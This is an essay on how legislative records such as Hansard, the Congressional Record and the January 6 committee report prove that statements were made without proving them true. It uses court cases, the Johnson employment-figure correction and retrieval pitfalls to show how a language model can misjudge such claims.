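# How language models should treat contested claims in official legislative records

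## What a legislative record proves and what it leaves open

A legislative record is any document that a legislature publishes about its own work. The best-known kind in Westminster-style parliaments is Hansard, the edited report of debates. Motions, committee reports, ministers' written answers and the evidence that outsiders submit to committees are legislative records too. Lawyers, journalists and historians rely on these records, as do language models. Because the records are official, they prove that somebody said, resolved or submitted something, but they often don't prove that it was true.

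Suppose a minister tells the House of Commons that a certain detention camp holds 12,000 people. It is hard to think of better evidence that the minister said this than the report of the debate, except a recording. As evidence that the camp holds 12,000 people, the report is only as reliable as the minister was on that subject at the time, and printing the statement in an official volume doesn't make it more reliable. The minister's reliability depends on who counted, who passed the figure up, and whether anyone along the way had a reason to distort it. The statement should raise a reader's confidence in the figure only to the extent that the minister was more likely to make it if the figure was true than if it was false. That difference may be large for a routine figure from a competent department. It may be close to zero for a denial of wrongdoing, which a guilty government and an innocent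 one would both issue.

A claim is contested when informed parties dispute it, or when someone has challenged it and nobody has settled the question. Legislative records contain many such claims because debating them is part of a legislature's job.

### Who writes the record, and who checks it

The staff of each House write Hansard. Alexander (2023), who shadowed reporters at work, describes the routine in *Speech in the British Hansard*. Each reporter sits in the chamber for five to ten minutes and then writes up that turn from digital audio, taking up to 45 minutes for a five-minute turn. Reporters who are unsure of a word can send the speaker a note to ask. The text should be available within three hours of the speech, according to UK Parliament's *About Hansard (the Official Report)*. Reporters check the wording, such as the name of a place or the title of a report that a member has mentioned.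 They are not responsible for checking whether the speaker was right, though ministers and members who discover their own errors can publish a correction later.

A motion is a proposal that a member puts to the chamber. The record shows its text, the result and, if the House divided, how each member voted. Clerks check that the motion is in order. A majority can adopt the text as the House's position, but the vote does not affect whether the factual statements in it are true.

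Committee reports are checked more than speeches are, which is a reason to give a committee's finding more weight than a single speech. At Westminster, a select committee is a group of members from several parties who examine a department or a topic. It takes written and oral evidence, and the chair then presents a draft report, which the members amend and agree in private, according to UK Parliament's *Considering and amending reports*. Another member may propose a rival draft, but this is rare. House of Commons guidance for witnesses says the government should reply within two months. By then, politicians from different parties have debated the finding, and the department it criticises has had a chance to answer. Still, the committee can test only what witnesses and its own staff bring to it, and members sometimes settle on wording they can all accept rather than the wording the evidence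 best supports.

A written answer is a reply to a member's question, issued by a minister's department in the minister's name. Officials review it before it is sent, and nobody can interrupt it. Hansard stopped publishing these answers in October 2014, so a search limited to Hansard misses later ones.

Submitted evidence has the widest range of authors, since almost anyone may write in. The British Academy of Management warns contributors to inquiries that a submission must be new material and that the committee must formally accept it before the author publishes it. Under the Scottish Parliament's *Policy on treatment of written evidence by subject and mandatory committees*, committees normally publish all the relevant evidence they receive. A false submission can meet these conditions as easily as a true one. Both then appear on the parliament's own website, and a careless citation can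 present a company's claim as the committee's finding.

### Edited speech, and speech that nobody made

Hansard is an edited report, and its editors have never claimed that it was verbatim. Its working definition, from a parliamentary committee of 1893, is a report that omits repetitions and corrects obvious mistakes but "leaves out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech". In Hansard (1991), the Speaker of the Commons repeats that definition to the House, adds that tape recordings are no check on the official text, and rules that one recent alteration went beyond acceptable correction.

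Alexander observed that Hansard reporters remove hesitations and false starts, along with "actually" and "really" where they add nothing. If a member uses the wrong form of address for a colleague, the reporter corrects it without marking the change. The most relevant edit for factual claims is the removal of "I think" and "I believe". Reporters commonly cut these phrases where they are filler and keep them where the speaker is signalling how firmly he or she holds the view. They sometimes consult colleagues about which is the case. A claim printed without qualification may therefore have been slightly more tentative when spoken. This effect should not be overstated, because Alexander concludes that Hansard has been a highly accurate record of the content of speeches since 1909, when Parliament took the reporting over from private firms, even if it does not fully preserve how members spoke.

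The older volumes of Hansard are mostly summary in the third person. William Cobbett, who began the series in 1804, employed no reporters. He and the Hansards after him compiled the debates from newspapers, with help from members who sent in or corrected their own speeches. The word "I" appears in the volumes before 1892 at less than a third of its rate in those since 1909. When Robert Peel roused the Commons to a frenzy in February 1843, Hansard took its text from the next morning's *Times*, including the bracketed note that applause had drowned out the end of a sentence. Even the claim that "the minister said p" therefore needs some caution for a speech of that period. The online version needs a little more, because most of the digital text from before 2010 comes from scans of printed volumes and, as UK Parliament warns, may contain errors.

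Words are rarely removed outright, but it does happen. *Unfit for Hansard?* (Feldman, 2025) recounts how censors cut passages from speeches for security reasons during the Second World War. In 1966 the Chancellor of the Exchequer struck out some words that farmers might have taken as a slur. The reporters accepted the change, but the Speaker decided that they should not have, and the passage was restored in the bound volume. In 2008 the first version attributed a shouted obscenity to the wrong MP, who was reportedly incensed, and the Speaker removed it altogether. Practice also varies between parliaments. The Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement* calls for a more strictly verbatim approach on politically sensitive subjects. In the Scottish Parliament, speakers have 20 days to suggest corrections, after which the text becomes the authoritative record and no longer changes,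 according to the parliament's *About the Official Report*.

The American counterpart, the Congressional Record, can depart much further from what happened in the chamber. The US Code requires "substantially a verbatim report of proceedings", which sounds like the British formula, but members of Congress may also "revise and extend" their remarks. Official reporters take down everything members say, then make copies available to members and staff, who refine the text (Amer 2008, *Congressional Record*). Members may also sign and hand in remarks they never delivered. The Joint Committee on Printing's *Laws and Rules for Publication of the Congressional Record*, in a version printed in 2003, limits revisions by members of the House of Representatives to corrections of grammar, typography and technical slips. Added remarks must follow the spoken ones in a distinctive type, and the member may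 not remove words actually spoken. A bullet symbol goes before and after any statement that was entirely unspoken.

A Senate case shows how the bullet that marks inserted text in the Congressional Record can fail. In December 2005, as Congress was passing the Detainee Treatment Act, senators disagreed about whether it would end court cases that prisoners at Guantanamo Bay had already begun, including Salim Ahmed Hamdan's. The Record for 21 December prints a long exchange in which Senators Lindsey Graham and Jon Kyl agree that it would. Slate (2006) reported that the exchange never took place. Senate officials confirmed that it was inserted just before the act passed, and neither man appears on the television recording of the debate. The text has no bullet and reads like live speech, with Kyl remarking that their allotted time is nearly up and a third senator, Sam Brownback, asking to interrupt.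 Graham and Kyl then cited the exchange in a brief to the Supreme Court and told the justices that readers should presume live debate wherever the bullet is missing.

The US Supreme Court majority in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) gave the exchange between Senators Graham and Kyl little weight, noting that their statements appeared to have been added to the Record after the debate and that everything senators said during the debate supported the opposite reading. The Record was poor evidence even for "the senator said p", if saying means speaking aloud to colleagues who can answer, though it was still good evidence of what Graham and Kyl thought.

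### What English courts let Hansard prove

English judges have had to distinguish the two propositions because of parliamentary privilege, the legal protection of what people say and do in parliamentary proceedings. Its most famous statement is Article 9 of the Bill of Rights of 1689, which protects debates and proceedings from being "impeached or questioned in any court or place out of Parliament". As Fowles (2026) points out in *A Practical Guide to United Kingdom Parliamentary Privilege in Judicial Review Proceedings*, the article is only one aspect of the privilege. It reflects a wider principle that courts and Parliament each keep to their own constitutional role.

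*Kimathi & Ors v Foreign And Commonwealth Office* (2017), a High Court case, sorted parliamentary extracts by purpose. The claimants were suing the British government over events in Kenya during the colonial Emergency of the 1950s, and they offered 356 extracts from Hansard. They relied on 308 only to show that Parliament had discussed Kenyan issues, and nobody objected. They relied on the content of the other 48, and Mr Justice Stewart had to decide whether the court could allow that.

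Many readers of Hansard would accept the claimants' argument without noticing. The claimants argued that Parliament is a serious place, that officials take care to give ministers reliable information for it, and that nothing in the evidence suggested any speaker had disbelieved what he told the House. They concluded that Hansard could prove both that a speaker believed his statement and that it was true. They added that this could not amount to "questioning" Parliament, because they were relying on what ministers had said, not attacking it.

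The judge refused because the government did not admit the underlying facts, so a court that used Hansard to establish them would have to rule on whether the minister had been accurate, which it may not do whichever way it would rule. His example was a minister's statement that 12,000 detainees were held in a camp called Manyani. Even if nobody contradicted the figure, he reasoned, the court would still be ruling on its accuracy, and if any evidence in the files pointed the other way, the court would have to weigh it against the minister's statement. If the two sides agreed on the number, they would not need Hansard. The bar also applied to the government, which could not have used a minister's statement to rebut the claimants' other evidence. It would remain even if the person who made the statement had died, or if a member or the Speaker of the House consented to the statement's use.

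An appendix to the judgment deals with each of the 48 extracts. The claimants withdrew five. The judge refused 39, nearly always on the ground that the claimants were trying to prove "extraneous facts", meaning facts about the world outside Parliament, such as casualty figures, the number of executions, an outbreak of typhoid at Manyani and malnutrition among children. He allowed the remaining four for limited purposes. The court could hear that Barbara Castle had asked a question, but could not treat the Secretary of State's reply about a detainee as information. It could hear that the Commons had rejected a motion for an inquiry into the prisons and camps, by 288 votes to 232. It could also hear the supporters' reasons, but could not take them as evidence of the facts they alleged. It could hear what members had said in two 1959 debates about deaths at the Hola camp, and nothing further.

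It can be useful just to show that somebody said something. The government had an extract of its own, from 8 May 1957, in which someone in the Commons mentioned the "dilution technique", a way of managing detainees. The government wanted the extract only to show that the technique had not been a secret, so it did not matter whether the description was right.

The High Court had already considered the use of select committee opinions nine years earlier, in *Office of Government Commerce v Information Commissioner* (2008). A member of the public had asked for unpublished reviews of the government's identity card programme, and an MP, Mark Oaten, had asked for the "traffic light" ratings in them. The Information Tribunal ordered disclosure, drawing support from a report in which the Commons Work and Pensions Committee had favoured publishing such reviews. Mr Justice Stanley Burnton quashed the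 decision because of that reliance. He held that the tribunal had to decide on the evidence before it, whereas the committee had formed its view on different evidence. He also found the reliance unfair to whichever party disagreed with the committee, since that party would have to either argue that the committee was wrong, and so risk a breach of privilege, or accept an opinion it disagreed with. The tribunal could still consider a committee's terms of reference, the scope of its work and, if both sides accepted it as accurate, evidence given to the committee.

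The case also contains a written answer whose correctness was disputed. In March 2005 Paul Boateng, then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, told Oaten that the ratings were exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. The judge, Stanley Burnton, remarked that the tribunal's decision implied Boateng was wrong, but he then quashed that decision. Anyone who had read only the written answer or only the tribunal's decision would have taken the exemption for settled law or a mistake, respectively. He thought it better that ministers not use parliamentary answers to announce how the act applies to a particular case.

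Stanley Burnton traced the law of privilege to members' freedom of speech and the separation of powers between legislature and courts, so applying it does not amount to a finding that Parliament is unreliable. In Kimathi, the government said it did not know whether its predecessors' figures were correct, but it did not suggest that they had misled the House. The rule also depends on where the words appear. The court could use a Foreign Secretary's 2013 statement about Kenya because the government had also published it on its website, though the words were no more reliable there than in Hansard. Other legal systems have different rules, and an American court has admitted parts of a congressional committee's report as evidence of what the committee found.

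A language model therefore has no reason to copy the exclusion. Stewart observed that journalists and historians regularly question what members have said in Parliament, and a model answering a question about Kenya in the 1950s is doing their kind of work, not a judge's. It may treat a minister's figure as evidence and compare it with the camp's own files. The habit in Kimathi of asking what an extract is supposed to prove before using it does carry over. So does one of Stanley Burnton's reasons, which is not a constitutional one. A committee's opinion rests on evidence that somebody else heard, so anyone who adopts the opinion relies on evidence they have not seen.

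### How a language model meets these records

A model can encounter a legislative record in two ways. One is training, in which the developer's software adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts text well across an enormous collection of documents. Parliamentary debates are an obvious candidate for such collections because they are very long and free to read online. The Hansard corpus that Alexander and colleagues built holds 1.6 billion words for 1803 to 2005 alone. Training does not store these documents for the model to look up later, so a model may be able to produce the figure of 12,000 but not the name of the minister, the date, or the objection that an opposition member raised a minute later.

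The other way is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages that look relevant to the user's question and the model writes its answer from them. The speaker and date may now be available to the model, if whoever built the search kept them attached to the passage. Layout is easier to lose, because converting the record to plain text can drop the distinctive type or bullet that marks an insertion in the American record as something nobody said.

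Attribution means saying who made a claim, where and when, instead of stating it as fact. For example, a model would write "The minister told the Commons that the camp held 12,000 people" instead of "The camp held 12,000 people." This separates the fact that the minister made the claim from the claim itself, which is enough for some questions. Often, though, the reader wants to know how many people were in the camp. That question is harder, and a model that only names the minister hasn't answered it.

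A legislative record leaves open whether the claims in it are true, so a model's confidence in them needs to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often such claims prove true. Of all the claims to which a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 80 per cent, about 80 in every 100 are true. A model that gave 95 per cent to every ministerial statement because Hansard had printed it would be well calibrated only if ministers were right 95 times in 100. Even then, it would be treating routine statistics and denials of wrongdoing alike. This error, called deference to official status, is raising confidence in a claim by more than its publication by an official body justifies.

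Passages given to a model sometimes disagree with each other or with what the model learned in training, which is called a knowledge conflict. Someone who asked in 2006 whether the Detainee Treatment Act ended Hamdan's case could have found in the Congressional Record both the exchange between Graham and Kyl and the statements of Senator Carl Levin, a co-sponsor of the act, who maintained that pending cases would survive. Both come from the same official publication, so a model can't use official status to choose between them. A better basis for choosing is that other senators could have heard Levin and answered him, whereas nobody in the chamber heard the exchange between Graham and Kyl.

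## An error in Hansard and its correction

At Prime Minister's Questions on 5 January 2022, Boris Johnson told the House of Commons that record numbers of people were in work, "420,000 more than there were before the pandemic began". Hansard reported his words accurately, but the claim was false. Official estimates showed about half a million fewer people in work than before the pandemic.

Johnson kept repeating the claim. In *Written evidence submitted by the Rt Hon Sir Stephen Timms MP*, Timms (2022) counted twelve such statements between November 2021 and July 2022 and complained that Johnson had never clearly corrected them. Timms, a Labour MP, sent this evidence to the Procedure Committee, the group of MPs that reviews how the Commons conducts its business. His evidence quotes thirteen passages, though, and the total depends on whether one counts looser wordings such as "500,000 more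 jobs".

### Two ways of counting people in work

Johnson's number came from a real statistic. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts employees paid through the tax system, and there were more of them than before the pandemic. That count leaves out most self-employed people. The ONS also estimates total employment, which had fallen because self-employment had shrunk by more than payrolls had grown. Some of the self-employed had moved onto payrolls, as Timms pointed out, which raises the payroll count without putting anybody new into work.

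Ed Humpherson, head of regulation at the UK Statistics Authority, explained the difference to Downing Street on 1 February in *Statements on the number of people in work* (Humpherson, 2022). The Authority is the independent body that oversees official statistics. Humpherson compared 33.0 million people in employment in January to March 2020 with 32.5 million in September to November 2021, and concluded that it was incorrect to say the number had gone up. Johnson's staff had already told Humpherson that the Prime Minister meant payroll employment. On 2 February Johnson again told the Commons that more people were in work than before the pandemic, and on 23 February he put the increase at 430,000.

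A day later, Norgrove (2022), the chair of the authority, wrote to Johnson, calling the claim "wrong" and estimating that around 600,000 fewer people were in work. His figure is larger than Humpherson's because he compared different three-month periods. Norgrove added that if Johnson had been referring only to payrolls, that was a selective use of data and likely to mislead unless Johnson explained the distinction carefully.

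On 30 March Timms questioned Johnson at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of select committees examine the Prime Minister. Johnson said he accepted Norgrove's correction and thought he had already taken steps to correct the record. He made the claim again on 20 April. On 26 April he wrote to the committee's chair agreeing with Timms about the overall figures, and on 27 April he told the Commons that 500,000 more people were in "paid employment". In May the UK Statistics Authority told another MP that total employment was still below its earlier level and that its office had contacted the Downing Street briefing team several times.

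Johnson came closest to a correction in a written answer on 23 June to a different MP, Stuart Anderson. The answer gave total employment as 32.7 million, compared with 32.9 million at the end of 2019, and listed some of the columns of Hansard in which he had spoken on the subject. A reader can therefore find several of the false statements from the written answer, but has no way of finding the answer from any of those statements. When Timms asked why there had been no formal correction in Hansard, Johnson replied that "corrections and clarifications can be made in a number of ways".

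Timms believed that Johnson knew his answers were untrue. Johnson may instead have had a true payroll figure in mind and described it badly, but that is hard to believe of the statements he made after March. His state of mind makes no difference to someone who wants to know how many people had jobs. "People in work" includes the self-employed, and on that measure the statements were false.

### How a correction gets into Hansard

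The present system began in 2007. Until then ministers could correct themselves in five ways, including a private letter to the MP concerned, with a copy in the Commons Library and nothing in Hansard. The House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Corrections to the Official Report* proposed replacing nearly all of these with a single corrections page, and the House agreed that June. Correction by written answer, which Johnson used fifteen years later, was one of the methods the page was supposed to replace.

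When a minister's department finds a mistake, it contacts Hansard's staff, who check that the proposed correction is factual and can stand on its own. The minister must warn the MP whose question or speech led to the error. Hansard then prints the mistaken and corrected words together on the corrections page and adds a link to the online report of the original debate, leaving the original words unchanged. Hansard's *Written Corrections* (2025) gives a simple example. The employment minister, Dame Diana Johnson, had told MPs that women make up 51% of the workplace, and the page repeats her sentence with the figure changed to 48%.

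Leaving the mistake in place is sensible for a report of debates. Replacing 51% with 48% in the text of the debate would correct the employment figure but misreport what the minister said, and an MP who had replied to the wrong figure would appear to be talking nonsense. Hansard's editor, Jack Homer, made a similar point in the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). His staff will silently fix a slip that affects nobody, such as the date of a constituent's hundredth birthday, but they refuse to fix a mistake in a question that a minister has already answered on that basis.

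Members may correct factual errors in Hansard but may not use a correction to improve their arguments. UK Parliament's *Making a correction to Hansard* gives the example of a member who says that a council has set aside £60,000 for repairs when the sum is £50,000. The member may correct the figure, but may not add that the money is too little or mention another £100,000 for flood prevention. The member also may not update a figure that was right on the day and has since changed. Mark Spencer, then Leader of the House, told the Procedure Committee that members must not be able to "correct stupidity", by which he meant recasting a foolish remark after the public had reacted to it. A minister who needs to give a fuller explanation can make a written statement instead.

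Some permitted corrections change no figures, so software that looks only for changed figures would miss them. In December 2025 the schools minister Georgia Gould said that the government was investing £740 million in making school buildings more accessible. In her correction in Hansard, she said that the £740 million is to support children with special educational needs and disabilities, and that accessible buildings are only part of it.

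For years the link from an error to its correction was easy to miss. It consisted of a date, a volume number and a column number ending in "MC", for "ministerial correction", and an ordinary reader could not tell from it that a minister had withdrawn the statement above. Robert Hutton, a parliamentary sketch writer, complained to the committee that the link was literally in code. Henry Dyer of the *Guardian* had followed such links to a page that was blank apart from the words "Ministerial Correction", and readers had to know to click on to the next column. Homer agreed that the label was unclear to a non-expert. Few readers would have persevered, since people spent an average of one minute on Hansard, according to 2017 data.

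Corrections by point of order were even harder to find. A member raises a point of order by interrupting to ask the chair about procedure, but members also use it to admit mistakes. Until 2024 it was the only formal way for backbenchers and opposition spokespeople to correct the record, and some ministers used it too. In March 2016 Alun Cairns, a Wales Office minister, used one to correct a claim he had made several days earlier. The House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Correcting the record* (2023) points out that the original debate contained no sign of the correction, so a reader could conclude that Cairns had never made one. Will Moy, who then ran the fact-checking charity Full Fact, objected that after such a correction the false statement still stands, with "the official panoply of Parliament behind it".

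Ministers made an average of 1.06 formal corrections per sitting day between 2007 and 2022, according to the House of Commons Procedure Committee, which also quotes another committee's estimate of roughly 100 a year. The Commons typically sits on about 150 days a year, so the first figure implies a higher total of about 160. Both totals are very small compared with the number of factual statements ministers make.

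All of these corrections are voluntary. Full Fact wanted the Speaker to have a role when a member refuses to correct a misleading statement. Tom Goldsmith, a senior clerk, answered that forcing members to say they were wrong would restrict their freedom of speech, and that an outside referee might breach Article 9. He also doubted that many disputes have a clear answer, because the choice of dataset or period can change the result. This partly applies to the employment figures. The size of the fall depended on the period, but total employment was lower in every comparison that Timms, Humpherson and Norgrove made. The committee sided with Goldsmith and rejected the idea of a referee.

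### Use of the system since April 2024

The committee recommended opening the corrections page to every MP and making the links clearer. Mordaunt (2023) welcomed this for the government in *Correcting the Record*, and the House agreed in October 2023. The Speaker announced on 16 April 2024 that the changes were in place (Hansard, 2024). Any member may now submit a written correction. Hansard marks these, and corrections made by point of order or written statement, with a footnote in print and a hyperlink online. Staff also update a central list of corrections on Parliament's website each week.

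Ministers were still the main users of the new system in its first weeks. UK Parliament's *Hansard Corrections 2023-24* (2024) has eighteen entries between 15 April and 22 May 2024, when the list ends. Sixteen are from ministers. The other two are a written correction by Layla Moran, a Liberal Democrat, and a point of order by Dawn Butler of Labour. Eleven of the eighteen appeared within two weeks of the mistake, but the slowest, about measles, took four months.

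Backbenchers have continued to use the page. Roz Savage corrected a speech about a petition on geo-engineering in Hansard in June 2025, and Jeremy Corbyn used the page that October. Two more members outside the government made corrections that December, Jim McMahon on the 1st and Navendu Mishra on the 10th. Hansard's *Written Corrections* (2026) includes a correction from Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown in January, and Hansard printed another non-ministerial correction on 21 May. These examples show that the wider access matters, but they don't establish a yearly rate.

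Some corrections happen only because an outsider asks for them. Late in 2025 Anna McMorrin, a Wales Office minister, told MPs that the use of asylum hotels had nearly halved since the last election. After Full Fact contacted her, she changed the claim to say that hotel use had halved since its peak in the summer of 2023. The number of hotels had peaked at over 400, was already down to 213 when her party took office in July 2024, and fell by three in the government's first year.

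Many politicians who receive such a request do nothing. Full Fact's *MPs who have not corrected the record* has more than a hundred entries for claims made since the start of 2022, including two for false statements about employment that other Conservative MPs made in January of that year. The list can't show how often MPs refuse, because it covers interviews and social media as well as speeches, depends on Full Fact's judgement of what is misleading, and omits claims that the charity never checked. But it does show that a claim may remain uncorrected even when the MP who made it knows about the objection.

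### How a model can miss a correction

Search systems for language models usually cut long documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A passage from the debate of 5 January 2022 would contain Johnson's figure of 420,000 without a warning, because Hansard did not include one. Where Hansard does link an error to its correction, conversion to plain text tends to keep the link's visible words and lose its destination. The text of an older debate might then contain a column number ending in "MC", which the model would have to interpret. If the software puts footnotes at the end of the document, the warning may be in a passage that the search never returns.

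The layout of the corrections page creates another risk. The page prints the mistaken words in full above the corrected ones, so splitting the text between them produces a passage containing only the error, attributed to the minister who has just withdrawn it. A search for women's share of the workplace could then return the 51% sentence twice, from the original debate and from the corrections page, and a model might take the second for confirmation of the first. Keeping each correction whole and attaching it to the original statement before anyone searches the record would prevent this.

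Websites that republish Hansard add to the difficulty. In January 2026 a member used a point of order to withdraw comments that she had wrongly attributed to a Mr Dyson. One site's copy of *Point of Order* keeps the reference to the original column as plain text, so a reader can trace the error from the apology. A copy of the original column leads to the apology only if the site fetched the page again after Hansard changed it. Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2022) reproduces Johnson's explanation of why he had made no formal correction. A model given only this text could tell from it that he had "clarified" some earlier answers, but the text contains no employment figure, right or wrong.

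What a model learned in training can also be out of date. On 3 June 2025 Lucy Rigby, then a law officer, told MPs that the Serious Fraud Office had recovered £160 million between March 2021 and March 2024. Hansard printed her correction on 23 February 2026, more than eight months later. Training text collected in the autumn of 2025 would have included the mistake but not the correction, and careful training could not have supplied it. Collecting the text later helps only partly. Johnson made his claim about a dozen times, on some of the most widely reported occasions in Parliament, and gave the right total in one written answer, so a model that learns from the frequency of statements was probably trained on more copies of the wrong version.

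Humpherson's letter shows a safer way to publish a correction. It first gave employment in late 2021 as 32.4 million. Two days later his office changed this to 32.5 million and added a dated note at the foot. Any copy taken after that has the right figure in the sentence itself, even if the note is lost. Hansard can't do the same without misreporting the speaker, so anyone who feeds its text to a model has to attach the correction to the original statement themselves.

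A model might also infer that a statement with no correction is probably true, because ministers have a duty to correct their errors. The strength of that inference depends on what share of their false statements ministers correct. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident in a minister's figure, and ministers correct one in five of their false figures. There will almost certainly be no correction if the figure is true, and there is an 80 per cent chance of none if it is false. The absence of a correction is therefore 1.25 times as likely if the figure is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 1.25), so the model's confidence should rise from 90 per cent to just under 92. If ministers corrected nine in ten of their false figures, the ratio would be 10 and confidence should rise to almost 99 per cent.

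Nobody knows the real proportion, and it surely varies with the claim. A minister loses little by changing 51% to 48%. Johnson had much more to lose by withdrawing a boast about jobs, and he never issued a formal correction despite letters from the regulator and a direct question from Timms. So when a claim is politically useful, the absence of a correction should hardly change a model's confidence in it. The absence is also no evidence that a figure is still current, because the rules forbid members to update a figure that was right when they gave it. A correction is much stronger evidence, because ministers rarely correct statements that were right. It shows that the first version was wrong, but a model still needs to check the replacement against its source.

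### One question, answered from different evidence

Suppose a user asks whether more people were in work in Britain at the start of 2022 than before the pandemic, and the search returns only the passage from 5 January. A model that relies on this passage will answer that a record number of people were in work, 420,000 more than before the pandemic, and will cite Hansard. The citation is genuine and the quotation is exact, so a user who follows the link will be reassured.

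Attributing the claim helps only a little on its own. "Boris Johnson told the Commons on 5 January 2022 that 420,000 more people were in work" is true, but most people would take it as confirmation of the claim.

A good answer would begin by saying that, by an official estimate, around 600,000 fewer people were in work in October to December 2021 than in December 2019 to February 2020. It could then explain that Johnson told the Commons the opposite on 5 January 2022, using a figure that covered employees on payrolls and left out most self-employed people. It would add that the UK Statistics Authority called the claim wrong, that Johnson accepted this in March, and that he gave the lower total in a written answer on 23 June without formally correcting the January statement. The first sentence would give the user the fact they wanted, and the rest would explain to someone who has seen the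 Hansard passage why the model's answer differs from it.

The model can be very confident that the number had fallen, because the independent figures all show a fall and Johnson conceded it. It should be less definite about the size of the fall, which is half a million over Humpherson's periods and 600,000 over Norgrove's. The date in the answer also matters, because the shortfall was down to about 210,000 by July 2022, according to ONS figures in Timms's dossier, and an answer that was right for January would have been badly wrong by then.

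If the model has only the one passage and can't search further, it can't produce that answer. It can still report what Johnson said and when, say that it has not checked the figure against employment statistics, and refer the user to the ONS. It could also point out that "people in work" might mean employees or everyone with a job, a question Johnson's staff and the regulator argued about for months.

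## The January 6 report in a Colorado court

The UK Statistics Authority could show that Boris Johnson's employment claim was wrong by comparing two published estimates. Most findings in a committee's report are harder to check, because they concern what people did, knew and intended. In October 2023 a judge in Denver had to decide which of several hundred such findings from Congress's bitterly disputed January 6 report could count as evidence.

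The report came from a select committee that the US House of Representatives set up to investigate the attack on the Capitol. On 6 January 2021, a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters broke into the building while Congress was confirming Joe Biden's election. Seven Democrats and two Republicans sat on the committee. They held nine public hearings and drew on more than 70 witnesses, according to the January 6th Select Committee's *Executive Summary*. In their final report, published on 22 December 2022, they blamed Trump for the attack and recommended that prosecutors charge him.

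Six Colorado voters then used the report in a lawsuit, *Anderson v. Griswold*. Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars from office anyone who swore to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection. The voters argued that Section 3 disqualified Trump and asked the court to keep him off Colorado's 2024 Republican primary ballot. Parliamentary privilege would stop an English court from using a Commons report in this way, but American courts may use a congressional report to prove facts under certain conditions.

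### When an official report can prove facts

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. American courts normally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made it. A congressional report is hearsay if a party offers it to prove what happened at the Capitol, but not if the party offers it only to prove that Congress published it.

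Rule 803(8) of Colorado's rules of evidence, modelled on a federal rule, makes an exception to the hearsay rule for public records. In civil cases it admits "factual findings resulting from an investigation made pursuant to authority granted by law", unless the sources of information or other circumstances suggest that they are untrustworthy. The drafters of the federal rule assumed that officials usually do their duty and that a written record is better than an official's memory years later. To keep official findings out, the opposing party must therefore give reasons to distrust them.

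The US Supreme Court considered what counts as a finding in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988). A Navy training plane had crashed, killing both people aboard, and their families had sued the manufacturers. The manufacturers wanted the jury to read a Navy investigator's opinion that pilot error was the most probable cause. The court held that a conclusion can count as a factual finding if it rests on a factual investigation and is trustworthy. A footnote gives four factors, from the rule's drafters, for judging trustworthiness:

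- how soon after the events the investigation took place
- the investigator's skill or experience
- whether the investigator held a hearing
- possible bias, especially where somebody prepared the report with a lawsuit in mind.

All four factors affect how likely the investigator was to reach the finding even if it were false. Witnesses forget, an inexperienced investigator asks the wrong questions, and without a hearing there may be no one to contradict a mistaken witness. The drafters did not say how much each factor should count, and they did not mean the list to be complete.

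Judges look harder at the motives behind a congressional report than at those behind a Navy investigator's report, because members of Congress need votes and a Navy investigator usually does not. In *Barry v. Trustees* (2006), a federal judge in Washington wrote that congressional reports get no additional presumption of reliability for having come from Congress. The judge asked whether the findings came from a serious investigation or from "political grandstanding", and whether members of the minority party had refused to join the report or had recorded their dissent. The second question rests on the idea that a sound report is less likely to split a committee bitterly along party lines. The judge said the report in *Barry* had a strongly partisan foundation and excluded it from evidence.

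Other American judges have been blunter. *Brief for Former United States Attorneys as Amici Curiae Supporting Petitioner* (Shores, D'Emilio and Herber) quotes one who complained in 1986 of the "circus atmosphere" at committee hearings. That year an appeals court approved the exclusion of a subcommittee's report because it consisted of "the rather heated conclusions of a politically motivated hearing".

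Dissent is a useful sign, but it can mislead. Members may reject an accurate report because it embarrasses their party, or sign a weak one because its subject doesn't interest their voters.

### Rulings on several hundred findings

The voters' lawyers extracted 411 numbered findings from the January 6 report. Trump's lawyers objected to nearly all of them in *Intervenor Trump's Objections to Specific Findings Contained in January 6th Report* (Gessler and Blue, 2023). The court stamped the objections as received at 1:24 a.m. on 29 October. Judge Sarah Wallace issued her rulings at 4:33 that afternoon, and the trial began the next day.

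Much of the objection was general. Gessler and Blue called the whole report "poison" and argued that its two Republican members did not represent their party. They wrote out one set of complaints against the first finding and referred back to it for hundreds of others. Such complaints apply equally to a finding about the time of a phone call and a finding about Trump's state of mind, so they don't help a judge decide which to doubt. Gessler and Blue did accept that several of Trump's tweets were admissible, but not the committee's words around them.

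Their specific objections were more useful. Some findings relied on intelligence reports without saying who had written or vetted them. Others relied on interviews with witnesses the voters did not plan to call. Such a finding contains hearsay within hearsay, since the committee is repeating what someone else told it. The public-records rule covers the committee's own findings, but witness statements within them normally need a separate exception.

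In the Denver District Court's *Order re* (2023), Wallace excluded 115 findings completely and parts of 28 more, sometimes only a sentence or a few words. Several of the cuts begin where the committee starts to relay someone's account, at phrases such as "Jensen later told" and "Trump called us". She gave no reasons for individual rulings, but comparing them with the objections suggests some of her reasons.

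| Finding | What Trump's lawyers objected to | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | The committee's statement that it "found no evidence that the President expressed any remorse that day", which they called speculation | Admitted |
| 175 | A passage that relied on "outside experts" without naming them | Admitted up to the words "Outside experts", excluded from there on |
| 125 | Reliance on an interview with Pat Cipollone, Trump's White House counsel, after the judge had already excluded the transcript | Excluded |

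The admitted finding on remorse is good evidence that the committee looked for expressions of remorse from Trump that day and found none. Whether it is also good evidence that he expressed none to anyone depends on whom the committee managed to interview, and Trump himself never testified before the committee.

Finding 175 shows why it helps to divide a finding before judging it. Readers can't assess its unidentified experts, but that is no reason to reject the sentences that come before the mention of them. Finding 125 was excluded on legal grounds, because Trump's lawyers could not question Cipollone at the trial. A historian would still want to read his interview, since he worked in the White House and was there on 6 January.

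The rulings aren't perfectly consistent. Gessler and Blue cited the excluded testimony of William Barr, Trump's attorney general, in objecting to findings 153, 172, 213 and 217. Wallace excluded 213 and 217 but left 153 and 172 in. Those two may have had other support, or she may have made a mistake among the several hundred rulings she made in fifteen hours. She told the parties they could argue a point again if she had "egregiously or inadvertently erred".

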